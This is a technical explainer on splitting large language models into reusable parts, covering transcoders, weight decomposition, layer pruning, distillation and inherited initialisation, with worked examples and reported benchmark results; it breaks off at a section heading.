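# Decomposing a large language model into reusable components for distillation and analysis

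## The parts of a language model and how a decomposition is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are usually billions of unlabeled numbers. Decomposition means splitting a trained model into components that people can study or use separately. A component may be a whole layer of the network, a simpler function fitted to imitate that layer, or a fragment of a single weight matrix. Engineers want to build small, cheap models from the components of a large one instead of training them from scratch. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks arrive at their answers, want components simple enough to understand.

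### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell))$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the token's vector before layer $\ell$, "norm" rescales it to a standard size, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation. The running vector is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared channel, because layers only add to the stream and any later part can therefore use what an earlier part added.

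A layer, or block, normally has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads computes how much the current token should draw on each earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. The MLP handles each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, the neurons. A simple nonlinear function acts on each neuron (ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero), and a second matrix shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. After the last layer, a matrix produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

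*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small model with 67 million parameters and four layers. The stream is 768 numbers wide, and each layer has six heads and 3,072 neurons. Each layer also has six weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP, making 24 across the four layers.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) starts from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but applies only 37 billion to any one token, with 8 of 256 routed experts active.

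### Distillation

Ordinary training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, averaged over a text. In distillation, a small model (the student) also learns to match the whole probability distribution of a large one (the teacher). According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), developers now use distillation both to pretrain lightweight models and to strengthen reasoning later in training.

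If $z^t$ and $z^s$ are the teacher's and student's logits, the two distributions are $p^\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(z^t/\tau)$ and $q^\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(z^s/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ flattens both of them when it is above 1. The standard loss, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) sets it out, combines the true label with the teacher's softened prediction. One common way to write it is

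$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q^1) + \lambda\,\tau^2 \sum_i p_i^\tau \log\frac{p_i^\tau}{q_i^\tau}$$

where $y$ is the true next token and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal, and the factor $\tau^2$ makes up for that.

Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has three tokens: mat, sofa and moon. The teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0, which at $\tau=1$ give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The student's logits are 2, 2 and 0, giving 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The divergence is

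$$0.867\ln\tfrac{0.867}{0.468} + 0.117\ln\tfrac{0.117}{0.468} + 0.016\ln\tfrac{0.016}{0.063} \approx 0.35$$

Training on the label "mat" alone would push the probabilities of "sofa" and "moon" both towards zero. Training on the teacher's probabilities pushes "sofa" down only as far as 0.117, so the student also learns that "sofa" is much more likely than "moon". At $\tau=2$ the teacher's probabilities for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the two unlikely tokens contribute more to the training signal.

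Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the reverse KL divergence, which researchers now often prefer for language models. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, suspected that this preference came from leaving the temperature at 1. They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a 0.1-billion one and scored its answers by their word overlap with reference answers. At $\tau=1$, the reverse form scored 23.2 and the forward form 19.7. With the temperature tuned for each, the forward form scored 25.5 and the reverse form 23.7. These models are old and small, so the result does not settle which loss to use today, but it makes comparisons run only at $\tau=1$ weak evidence.

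### Three ways to split a model

The most obvious way to decompose a trained model is to divide it along a chosen architectural boundary, into layers, heads, experts or neurons. Each part keeps its original weights, so the decomposition is exact until someone removes a part. However, these parts may not match the functional divisions in the model's computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that a whole MLP or attention head plays many unrelated roles across different texts, and single neurons often respond to a mixture of concepts.

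A second approach records a part's inputs and outputs while the model processes a large amount of text, then fits a new function that produces roughly the same output from the same input. The remaining difference is the reconstruction error. This stand-in may be a transcoder, which is a wide network with few active units that imitates an MLP, or a replacement block that needs less compute and is meant for actual use. The original model with stand-ins in place is called a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with transcoder features, and the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts. They excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

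The third approach leaves the layers' activity alone and works on the weights. A weight matrix $W$ goes in, and out comes a list of simple matrices that add up to it:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each product $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one component, which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. $\Delta$ is the remainder, so the sum is exact. Bushnaq and colleagues favour this method because the components are parts of the weight matrix that does the computing, whereas a substitute has a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates. Any error comes from running the model on a few of the components and dropping the rest.

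### Two meanings of "reusable"

People call a component reusable if it recurs across many inputs within one model, or if it still works when moved into another model.

There is good evidence for recurrence, at least for large parts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) pointed to simple attention heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, which contribute to many different tasks. Li and Subramani measured the effect more broadly, scoring each head and MLP for its influence on the answer over 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. They kept the top tenth for every example. In the median case, 88.6% of the parts kept were kept in at least half of the task's examples. For individual neurons the figure was 3.9%. The large parts also recurred across tasks. Ablating (switching off) the set belonging to another task did nearly as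 much damage as ablating the task's own set. However, a second scoring method picked rather different parts, so what counts as recurring depends partly on the scoring method.

None of this means that a part will work in another model. A counterexample follows from the mathematics in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026). Once the adjustable scales of a transformer's normalisation steps are folded into the neighbouring matrices, we can multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation matrix $G$ and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from the stream. This rotates every vector in the stream by $G$ and produces a twin with different weights but exactly the same output on every input.

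An MLP in the original might read the first coordinate of the stream, which there carries the information that a noun is plural. In the twin, that information lies along some other direction, and the first coordinate holds something else. The MLP would therefore fail if it were moved unaltered into the twin, even if it had been active on every input in the original and its counterpart had been just as active in the twin.

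Independently trained models seem to differ in roughly this way. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector from the stream as a combination of a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. An autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70m reconstructed vectors from another copy, trained from a different random start, less accurately than always guessing the average vector would. A single fitted rotation removed nearly all of the extra error. This is one author's work on very small models, but it is consistent with a cruder test on larger ones. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) reports that overwriting token vectors in Gemma-3-4B with the unconverted vectors of Qwen3-4B for the same tokens reduced accuracy to chance.

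A trained converter helps when joining parts of different models, but the combined model still performs worse than at least one of the originals. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) ran the first layers of one model, applied a fitted linear map with an offset, and finished in the later layers of a larger model from the same family. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a cross-entropy of 3.08, against 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. Going from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave 3.28, against 2.36 for the 9B model alone. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) used a trained adapter to join a transformer to RWKV, a recurrent network, and chose a pair with the same tokenizer, depth and width. The hybrids could answer multiple-choice questions, but none matched the accuracy of the original transformer.

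Models with a recent common ancestor are the exception, and their parts can sometimes be exchanged without further training. Klagges and colleagues put the routed experts of DeepSeek-R1 into DeepSeek-V3-0324, and the hybrid performed about as well as R1 while writing roughly 40% fewer tokens. Both models descend from DeepSeek-V3, so their streams presumably still use much the same coordinates. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same explanation for why whole layers could be swapped between two fine-tuned versions of one model, and predicts that swapping will require buffer layers if the versions are trained for longer.

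### What the tests measure

The simplest test is to run the decomposed model on ordinary text and measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. The 67-million-parameter model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the rank-one components present but the remainder $\Delta$ left out, and 2.84 with random partial ablation of the components their method classifies as unimportant for each token. The rise of 0.13 from 2.71 to 2.84 means that the typical probability given to the correct token falls by about 12%.

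A modified model might improve on some tokens and get worse on others while its average loss barely changes. The KL divergence to the original model detects these changes because it compares the two models' full output distributions at every token. This is the same formula used in distillation, with the original model as the teacher.

Both of those look at the end of the network. The fraction of variance unexplained looks at one point inside it:

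$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \mu \rVert^2}$$

where $x_k$ is a true vector, $\hat{x}_k$ its reconstruction and $\mu$ the average vector. Zero is perfect, 1 is no better than guessing the average, and McCann's unrotated autoencoder scored above 1. Some papers, *Aligned Training* (2026) among them, report explained variance, which is one minus this fraction. When Chen and colleagues carried an autoencoder from the smaller Gemma to the larger, it left between 0.21 and 0.42 of the variance unexplained. The measure weighs errors by their size and ignores their consequences, so a small error in a direction that later layers depend on can do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

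$L_0$ is the number of active components, meaning those the decomposition needs for one token. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues needs 205 on average, out of nearly 10,000 in use. A lower count is better only at equal accuracy. Counts from different methods are hard to compare because one transcoder feature may write to many layers, while a rank-one component belongs to a single matrix.

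People who want a working small model care more about the share of the benchmark score it retains, which is its score divided by the original model's. On multiple-choice tests, this measure makes weak models look better than they are. If guessing earns 25%, a small model that scores 50% when the original scored 70% retains 71% of the score but only 56% of the margin over guessing.

Pretraining compute recovered is the fraction of the original model's training compute at which it had the same loss as the decomposed model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed this kind of measure because the usual one, loss recovered, gives misleadingly high scores. Loss recovered is $(H^*-H_0)/(H_{\mathrm{orig}}-H_0)$, where $H^*$ is the loss with the stand-in, $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ the original loss and $H_0$ the loss after setting the vectors in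 question to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any stand-in scores well. Their autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on loss recovered, yet GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Small increases in loss lower the newer measure sharply because, late in training, even a small improvement takes a lot of compute. In the 67-million-parameter model, whose original loss is 2.71, a loss of 2.72 means 82% of the compute is recovered, and a loss of 2.84 means 27%.

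### Same outputs, different computation

A decomposition can do perfectly on most of these tests and still misdescribe the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its four inputs $a, b, c, d$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and it computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

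$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One of the first two equals 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of the other two equals 1 exactly when $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer adds all four, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so the answer is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore works in two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

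The experimenters then fitted a transcoder whose first-layer features could write directly to the second layer's output. According to the online account of the study, it reproduced both layers' outputs for all 16 possible inputs, but it did so with a lookup table. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations with the answer "yes" and wrote that answer directly, and no second-layer feature ever became active. Ablation reveals the difference, because cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original model, whereas the transcoder has no second step to disrupt. The training objective encouraged this shortcut because it penalised active features, and a feature already active in the first layer could also write to the second layer's output with little added penalty.

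Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, found a related failure in a transcoder trained on an even simpler target, the absolute value of each input. When one data point made up 5% of the training set, the transcoder learned a feature that detected that point and output a memorised answer, although the original function stored no such answer.

People disagree about how much unfaithfulness matters. In the discussion under the online account, one reader cared about it only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Someone replied that two procedures for multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different procedures. The reader's standard is enough for making a smaller model, but finding out whether a model calculated an answer or had memorized it requires the stricter standard that the procedures match too.

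Splitting the weights does not by itself solve this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that has one component for each training text, tuned to reproduce the model's exact output on that text, plus a leftover component that makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition needs only one active component per text and has no output error on the training data, but it explains nothing. To rule it out, they use a stricter ablation test, in which the output must stay intact when the supposedly unimportant components are removed in any combination, including partial removals chosen to do the most damage.

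## Removing and reusing whole layers

The simplest way to shrink a large model is to delete some of its layers. A transformer tolerates this because its layers only add to the residual stream. In an ordinary chain of functions, each step works only on the output of the previous step, so deleting one would break everything downstream. When layer $\ell$ of a transformer is deleted, the next layer receives $x_\ell$ instead of $x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell))$. That vector has the right width and coordinates, and it still holds everything earlier layers added.

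The residual stream vector after a layer is often close to the vector before it, especially deep in the network. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that each layer normalises its input, so its update is about the same size at any depth, while the stream keeps growing. In a network with random weights, the length of the stream vector after $L$ layers is proportional to $\sqrt{L}$. Suppose the vector has length $\sqrt{L}$ and the next layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is then $\sqrt{L/(L+1)}$, which is 0.89 at $L=4$ and 0.98 at $L=30$. The proof covers only untrained networks, but Men and colleagues measured the same pattern in trained ones.

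The last layer is an exception. Deleting it raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) on a sample of books from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only that layer's attention gave 7.65, and deleting only its MLP gave 12.35. Men and colleagues suspect that the final MLP functions as part of the output step that turns the stream into token scores.

### Choosing which layers to remove

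Men and colleagues rank layers by Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity of a layer's input and output, averaged over the tokens of some sample text:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell+1}}{\lVert x_\ell\rVert\,\lVert x_{\ell+1}\rVert}\right]$$

If a layer receives the stream vector $(3, 4)$ and adds $(1, -1)$, it outputs $(4, 3)$. The dot product of input and output is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$ and the Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine, is 0.04. A layer that adds $(-7, -1)$ to the same input outputs $(-4, 3)$, which is at right angles to the input, so its Block Influence is 1. The rule deletes the layer with the lower score first. It needs only one pass over unlabelled text, but it ignores vector length. A layer that adds $(3, 4)$ doubles the vector and gets a score of zero, even though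 everything later layers add now counts for half as much.

Deleting the 9 lowest-scoring of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, with no retraining, left the model able to answer multiple-choice questions but hardly able to write. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, while its summarisation score fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a version of the model with weights stored at lower precision, the same cut left the MMLU score unchanged but raised perplexity from 8 to 41.

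An even simpler rule is to delete layers starting from the end of the model. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) used similarity to choose a block of consecutive layers to remove, then repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. According to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, removing the deepest layers worked almost as well. Llama 2 70B's scores on question-answering tests stayed flat until about 40–50% of the layers had been removed, then collapsed. Men and colleagues also tried removing layers from the end and found that this worked well on MMLU but badly on perplexity.

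Other researchers doubt that similarity is the right thing to measure. Yang et al., in *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models*, report better results from ranking blocks by the entropy of their hidden vectors. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a layer can have a Block Influence arbitrarily close to zero and still be essential, because later layers can amplify a tiny change. In the open model OLMo, layer 16 scores very low, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Across three models, the correlation between a layer's similarity score and the effect of removing it ranged from moderate (0.46 in magnitude, for Pythia) to very weak (0.15, for OLMo).

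An alternative to Block Influence is to temporarily delete each layer in turn, test the model, permanently remove the layer whose absence does the least harm, and repeat the process with the remaining layers. The repetition matters because removing one layer can make another more or less important. With a quarter of Llama 3 8B removed and no retraining, this method kept an average accuracy of 65.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 60.1 for Block Influence and 70.0 for the full model. However, it took hours instead of minutes, and its results depended heavily on the test data used to choose the layers. It scored 65.0 with a mixture of the eight benchmarks' training questions but only 50.2 with general web text, while Block Influence stayed near 60 whatever text it used.

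Retraining removes much of this difference. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, models missing a quarter of their layers scored 60.5 after retraining when the layers to remove were chosen by accuracy and 59.6 when they were chosen by similarity. Random removal was also competitive. With half the layers removed, the scores were 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for similarity and 20.5 for random choice. Hinostroza and colleagues used the test set to pick the best stage of training, which inflates the scores for all three methods. Still, the choice of method seems to matter mainly when many layers are removed or the model won't be retrained.

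Removing the least harmful layer at each step can still miss the best combination. Suppose layers A and B do the same job, so losing either costs little and losing both is a disaster. A ranking that measures each layer once, with all the others in place, would recommend deleting both. Re-measurement avoids that trap, but it cannot take back an early choice that turns out badly. *Block removal for large language models through constrained binary optimization* (2026) therefore chooses the whole set at once. It attaches a factor $\alpha_i$ to each block's update, equal to 1 when the block is present and 0 when it is absent, and approximates the loss as a quadratic function of these factors. With $s_i = 1$ for a removed block and $s_i = 0$ for a kept one, the general form is

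$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_i g_i s_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

where $g_i$ and $H_{ij}$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the factors. The terms with $i \neq j$ hold the extra damage, or the saving, from removing two blocks together. A solver then looks for the set of a given size with the lowest predicted damage.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the best set of eight blocks to remove was 20, 23, 25 and 27 to 31, whereas Block Influence with re-measurement removed the consecutive blocks 18 to 25. With so few blocks removed, the method only matched its rivals. When half of Llama 3.3 70B was removed, the method's pruned model scored almost 23 points higher on MMLU than its rivals' models. The predictions are rough, though. In a hybrid model from NVIDIA, removing the three expert layers with the lowest predicted damage significantly reduced accuracy, while removing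 a set much further down the list kept good scores.

### Distilling after each removal

Kovalev and Tikhomirov (2025), in *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models*, removed layers one at a time from Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36. At each step, they built every version of the current model with one layer missing and scored each on seven tests: English and Russian MMLU, summarisation, two text-copying tasks, and translation in both directions. They deleted the layer whose removal hurt the scores least, then trained the shortened model to imitate the original before repeating the process.

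Their training loss compares the student with the teacher at the output and at two places inside the network:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{100}\,\mathrm{KL} + \mathrm{MSE}(h_k) + \mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{last}})$$

Each MSE is the mean squared difference between the two models' hidden vectors, one measured after the last layer being trained ($h_k$) and the other after the model's final layer ($h_{\text{last}}$). Kovalev and Tikhomirov chose this loss in a trial with two layers removed. Removing the layers reduced the average score from 0.636 to 0.608, and training with the combined loss raised it to 0.626. Matching hidden vectors alone raised it to 0.625, so the trial shows little difference between the two losses. The plain KL term alone recovered none of the lost score.

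The differences were much larger once eight layers had gone:

| Model | Average of seven tests | English MMLU | Copying a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 36 layers | 0.636 | 0.680 | 1.00 |
| 28 layers, Block Influence measured once | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.02 |
| 28 layers, Block Influence re-measured | 0.142 | 0.285 | 0.03 |
| 28 layers, test scores re-measured | 0.179 | 0.594 | 0.00 |
| 28 layers, Block Influence re-measured, with distillation | 0.352 | 0.405 | 0.16 |
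| 28 layers, test scores re-measured, with distillation | 0.574 | 0.562 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.601 | 0.622 | 1.00 |

Without distillation, even careful selection of layers produced a model that could not copy a page of text, though it still answered most of the same exam questions. Distillation restored its ability to copy. Removing more layers, to leave 24, a third fewer than the original, gave a score of 0.519, a loss of 18%.

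The seven tests used to choose which layers to remove were also used for the final scores, so those scores probably overstate how well the method would work on new tasks. The 28-layer model, with 2.47 billion parameters, also scored below Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model that was already available, so anyone who just wanted a good small model would have done better to download that one.

Developers use the approach where no suitable small model exists. In *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding*, Dadas, Poświata and colleagues (2026) cut a 24-layer Polish text classifier, meant for use in a bank, to 12 and to 6 layers. They then trained the shorter versions, in one pass over a 150-billion-token corpus, to match the original's final-layer vectors. Removing three quarters of the layers cut the computation per text by three quarters but the parameter count only by half, from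 443 million to 216 million, because the table of token vectors stayed the same size.

### Starting a smaller model from inherited weights

Developers can also remove parts of a layer. Deleting an attention head removes its slices of the four attention matrices. Deleting an MLP neuron removes one row or column from each of the two MLP matrices. Deleting a channel, one coordinate of the residual stream, changes more of the model because every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream loses the matching row or column. The result is an ordinary but smaller model. Its predictions may be poor at first, but developers can start training from its weights instead of random numbers.

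Krishnakumar, Sukthanker and colleagues (2025), in *Where to Begin*, measured what such a start is worth. They cut sub-networks of about 0.4, 1 and 2.8 billion parameters out of two open models, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B. An evolutionary search chose the shapes:

1. Draw a population of candidates at random, each with its own number of layers, stream width, heads, head size and MLP neurons, and reject any outside the target size range.
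2. Cut each candidate out of the source model and measure its perplexity on Wikipedia text, with no training.
3. Keep the best, then create new candidates by changing one dimension of a survivor or by mixing the dimensions of two survivors with equal numbers of layers. Add some fresh random ones.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds.

The search used four sets of rules. The coarse rules keep the first layers, heads or channels up to a chosen number, so they remove layers only from the end. The fine-grained rules allow any selection. Both kinds had one version that gave every layer the same shape and another that let the shape vary between layers. Freer choice did not generally help. Before training, the coarse searches usually found better sub-networks, and after short training runs the most restrictive rules gave the best results at the largest size. A search of this length can sample only a tiny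 fraction of the fine-grained options.

The winning sub-networks then trained on 10 billion tokens, alongside models of identical shape with random starting weights:

| Parameters | Source model | Perplexity, random start | Perplexity, inherited start | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 389M | Pythia-6.9B | 26.20 | 23.66 | 10% |
| 407M | Pythia-12B | 29.57 | 27.33 | 8% |
| 1.04B | Pythia-6.9B | 21.84 | 17.77 | 19% |
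| 1.04B | Pythia-12B | 21.21 | 20.77 | 2% |
| 2.91B | Pythia-6.9B | 13.75 | 10.99 | 20% |
| 2.91B | Pythia-12B | 13.26 | 11.71 | 12% |

Starting from inherited weights gave better results in every comparison. The smallest, middle and largest sub-networks from the 6.9B model needed 1.53, 2.09 and 9.2 times fewer tokens, respectively, to reach the same perplexity as standard Pythia designs of similar size. With distillation from the source model added, the smallest and middle sub-networks needed 3.54 and 5.11 times fewer tokens.

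Surprisingly, the smaller source model, Pythia-6.9B, gave better sub-networks than Pythia-12B at all three sizes. One likely reason is that less of it had to be removed. A sub-network of 2.91 billion parameters keeps 42% of Pythia-6.9B but only 24% of Pythia-12B. The search also had more possible shapes to consider in the larger model, with no more rounds to do it in. The result is a reason not to assume that the largest available model is the best one to cut up, though two source models are too few to establish a rule.

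Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, found direct evidence that pruning a model heavily loses the benefit of its earlier training. They trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned it in several ways, and retrained the results on 50 billion more. With half the parameters removed, every pruned model beat a randomly initialized model of the same shape trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The advantage shrank as they removed more parameters, and had practically disappeared when they removed 81%.

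They also asked a harder question. The token savings in the Pythia study leave out the cost of training the source model, so Xu and colleagues gave the randomly started models all 250 billion tokens that the pruning route had used. The scores are average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

| What they removed (half the parameters) | Pruned, then 50B tokens | Random start, 50B tokens | Random start, 250B tokens |
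|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Stream channels and MLP neurons | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Individual weights | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

With equal numbers of training tokens, removing whole layers produced a worse model than training a small one from scratch. This comparison favored pruning, because equal tokens do not mean equal compute. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so training the small model on 250 billion tokens took nearly 40% less compute than the pruning route, which first had to train the 8B model. Deleting individual weights kept a small advantage over training from scratch, as did two other pruning methods that removed larger pieces.

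Inheritance therefore saves a great deal when someone else has already trained the large model, but little or nothing when the large model has to be trained only to be cut down. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of Japanese-focused models, reports that the benefit of reused weights also typically shrinks, or even turns negative, as training continues. Its developers still reused weights, both from small models to large ones and from large models to small ones, because they did not have the budget to train long enough for that to matter.

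### One inheritance for models of several sizes

A developer who needs models of five sizes would have to prune and retrain five times. Research on "learngenes" aims to extract one compact set of weights that can initialise all five. In *Learngene* (2023), a small auxiliary network selects which whole layers of a large "ancestry" model to keep. Each "descendant" model has those layers at the bottom and randomly initialised layers on top, and is then trained on its own task.

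Later versions generate the missing layers instead of initializing them randomly. *Exploring Learngene via Stage-wise Weight Sharing for Initializing Variable-sized Models* (2024) describes one method, TLEG, that stores two layers, $A$ and $B$, and makes every layer of a new model a weighted sum of them, $W_\ell = a_\ell A + b_\ell B$. Each additional layer needs only another pair of coefficients. *Extracting Multimodal Learngene in CLIP* (2025) builds a six-layer model from weighted sums and gets an eight-layer one by repeating each of the first two layers once. These methods vary the depth but not the width. *WAVE* (2024) removes this limit by assembling each weight matrix, whatever its size, from small shared templates instead of inheriting whole layers.

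Most of this work concerns image models, and it has not transferred well to language models. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted two learngene methods to GPT-2. The resulting models of 174 million parameters averaged 37.5 and 36.5 over six tasks, while a smaller model made by the paper's own method averaged 42.4.

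Their method distils a large model into a chain of progressively smaller ones, called anchors. To start a model of an intermediate size, it stretches the next smaller anchor by repeating layers or padding with zeros, trims the next larger one, and averages the two:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{small}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{large}}$$

Shi and colleagues report that a 138-million-parameter model started this way, with no further general training, beat a randomly started one that had seen 10 billion tokens, but their detailed results support a smaller claim. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the inherited model scored 30.6 and the randomly started one 29.3. However, the randomly started model had scored 31.8 after 1 billion tokens, and guessing would score 25. On summarisation, the randomly started model overtook the inherited one between 1 and 5 billion tokens.

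The training speed-up also varied widely. The 138-million-parameter model reached a given loss in 50 to 218 times fewer steps than a random start, and a 220-million-parameter model in about 4 times fewer. The first result is probably weak evidence about averaging, because that model was close to a copy of the smallest GPT-2. It has the same width and number of heads, with two extra layers, and it worked best with $\alpha = 0.9$. The factor of about four is a better guide to what a new size can gain, though neither figure includes the compute used to train and distill the anchors.

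### A natural unit or a convenient one

A layer is a practical unit for engineers to work with. It reads from and writes to the same residual stream as every other layer, so they can remove it without adding an adapter, and the smaller model runs faster on any hardware. Xu and colleagues got their best accuracy by deleting individual weights, but this gives almost no speedup on ordinary hardware.

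A layer is much less convincing as a unit of what the model computes. Removing one can affect some tasks far more than others. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing OLMo's layer 14 cut accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but by only 1% on a programming one. Removing one layer of Mistral improved mathematics performance by about 25%. But a layer's importance also changes when other layers are removed, which suggests that neighbouring layers share or duplicate work rather than each doing its own job. In Llama 2's last layer, the MLP is vital but the attention grouped with it hardly matters, and the MLP seems to belong with the output matrix, which is outside the layer.

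The definition of a layer also varies between models. In NVIDIA's hybrid, a layer may contain only attention or only experts, so removing one corresponds to removing half a layer from Llama.

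## Training replacement blocks one layer at a time

Instead of deleting a layer entirely, a developer can replace it with a version that needs less compute or memory and train that version to imitate the original. NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) builds a library of such replacements for every layer in a "parent" model and tests each one separately. It then picks the combination it predicts will reduce the model's performance least within given limits on memory and speed.

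### Building the library

The main example started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each layer has six options for attention. In the original, the attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, the stored vectors used to look up information from earlier tokens. Three alternatives reduce the eight sets to four, two or one, and two others replace the attention with a single matrix or remove it. The MLP has nine options: its full width, six narrower widths from 87% down to 10%, a single matrix, or nothing.

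Six attention options and nine MLP options give 54 versions of each layer, so there are $54^{80}$ possible models, or about $10^{138}$, far too many to build and test.

Training every combination of attention and MLP versions in every layer would take up to 4,320 runs. Bercovich and colleagues instead trained the attention and MLP versions separately, each alongside the layer's other part, kept frozen in its original form, and joined them afterwards. The originals and the deletions need no training, which leaves four attention versions and seven MLP versions per layer, or 880 pieces to train.

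The replacement blocks start from the parent's weights. A narrower MLP keeps the neurons that contribute most to the layer's output. A neuron's contribution is $|a_i|\,\lVert w_i\rVert$ averaged over the tokens in sample text, where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on a token and $w_i$ is its output weight vector. In an attention layer with fewer key-value heads, the new heads start from averages of the original heads' weights.

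Each piece then trains on the parent's own activations. It receives the vectors that enter the parent's layer and learns to produce what the parent's layer produces. The loss is

$$L = \frac{\lVert o_p - o_c\rVert^2}{\lVert o_p\rVert^2}$$

where $o_p$ is the parent layer's output and $o_c$ the piece's output. If the parent outputs $(3,4)$ and the piece outputs $(3,3)$, the loss is $1/25 = 0.04$. A piece that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. Researchers fit transcoders layer by layer in much the same way, though their aim is to make a layer readable.

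This procedure is called blockwise local distillation. The pieces don't depend on each other, so they can all train at the same time on different GPUs. Training used about one billion tokens, whereas the parent's training took more than 15 trillion. Cutting this to a quarter of a billion barely changed the finished model's MMLU score, from 78.5 to 78.3, but lowered its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, from 8.98 to 8.51.

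### Scoring and choosing

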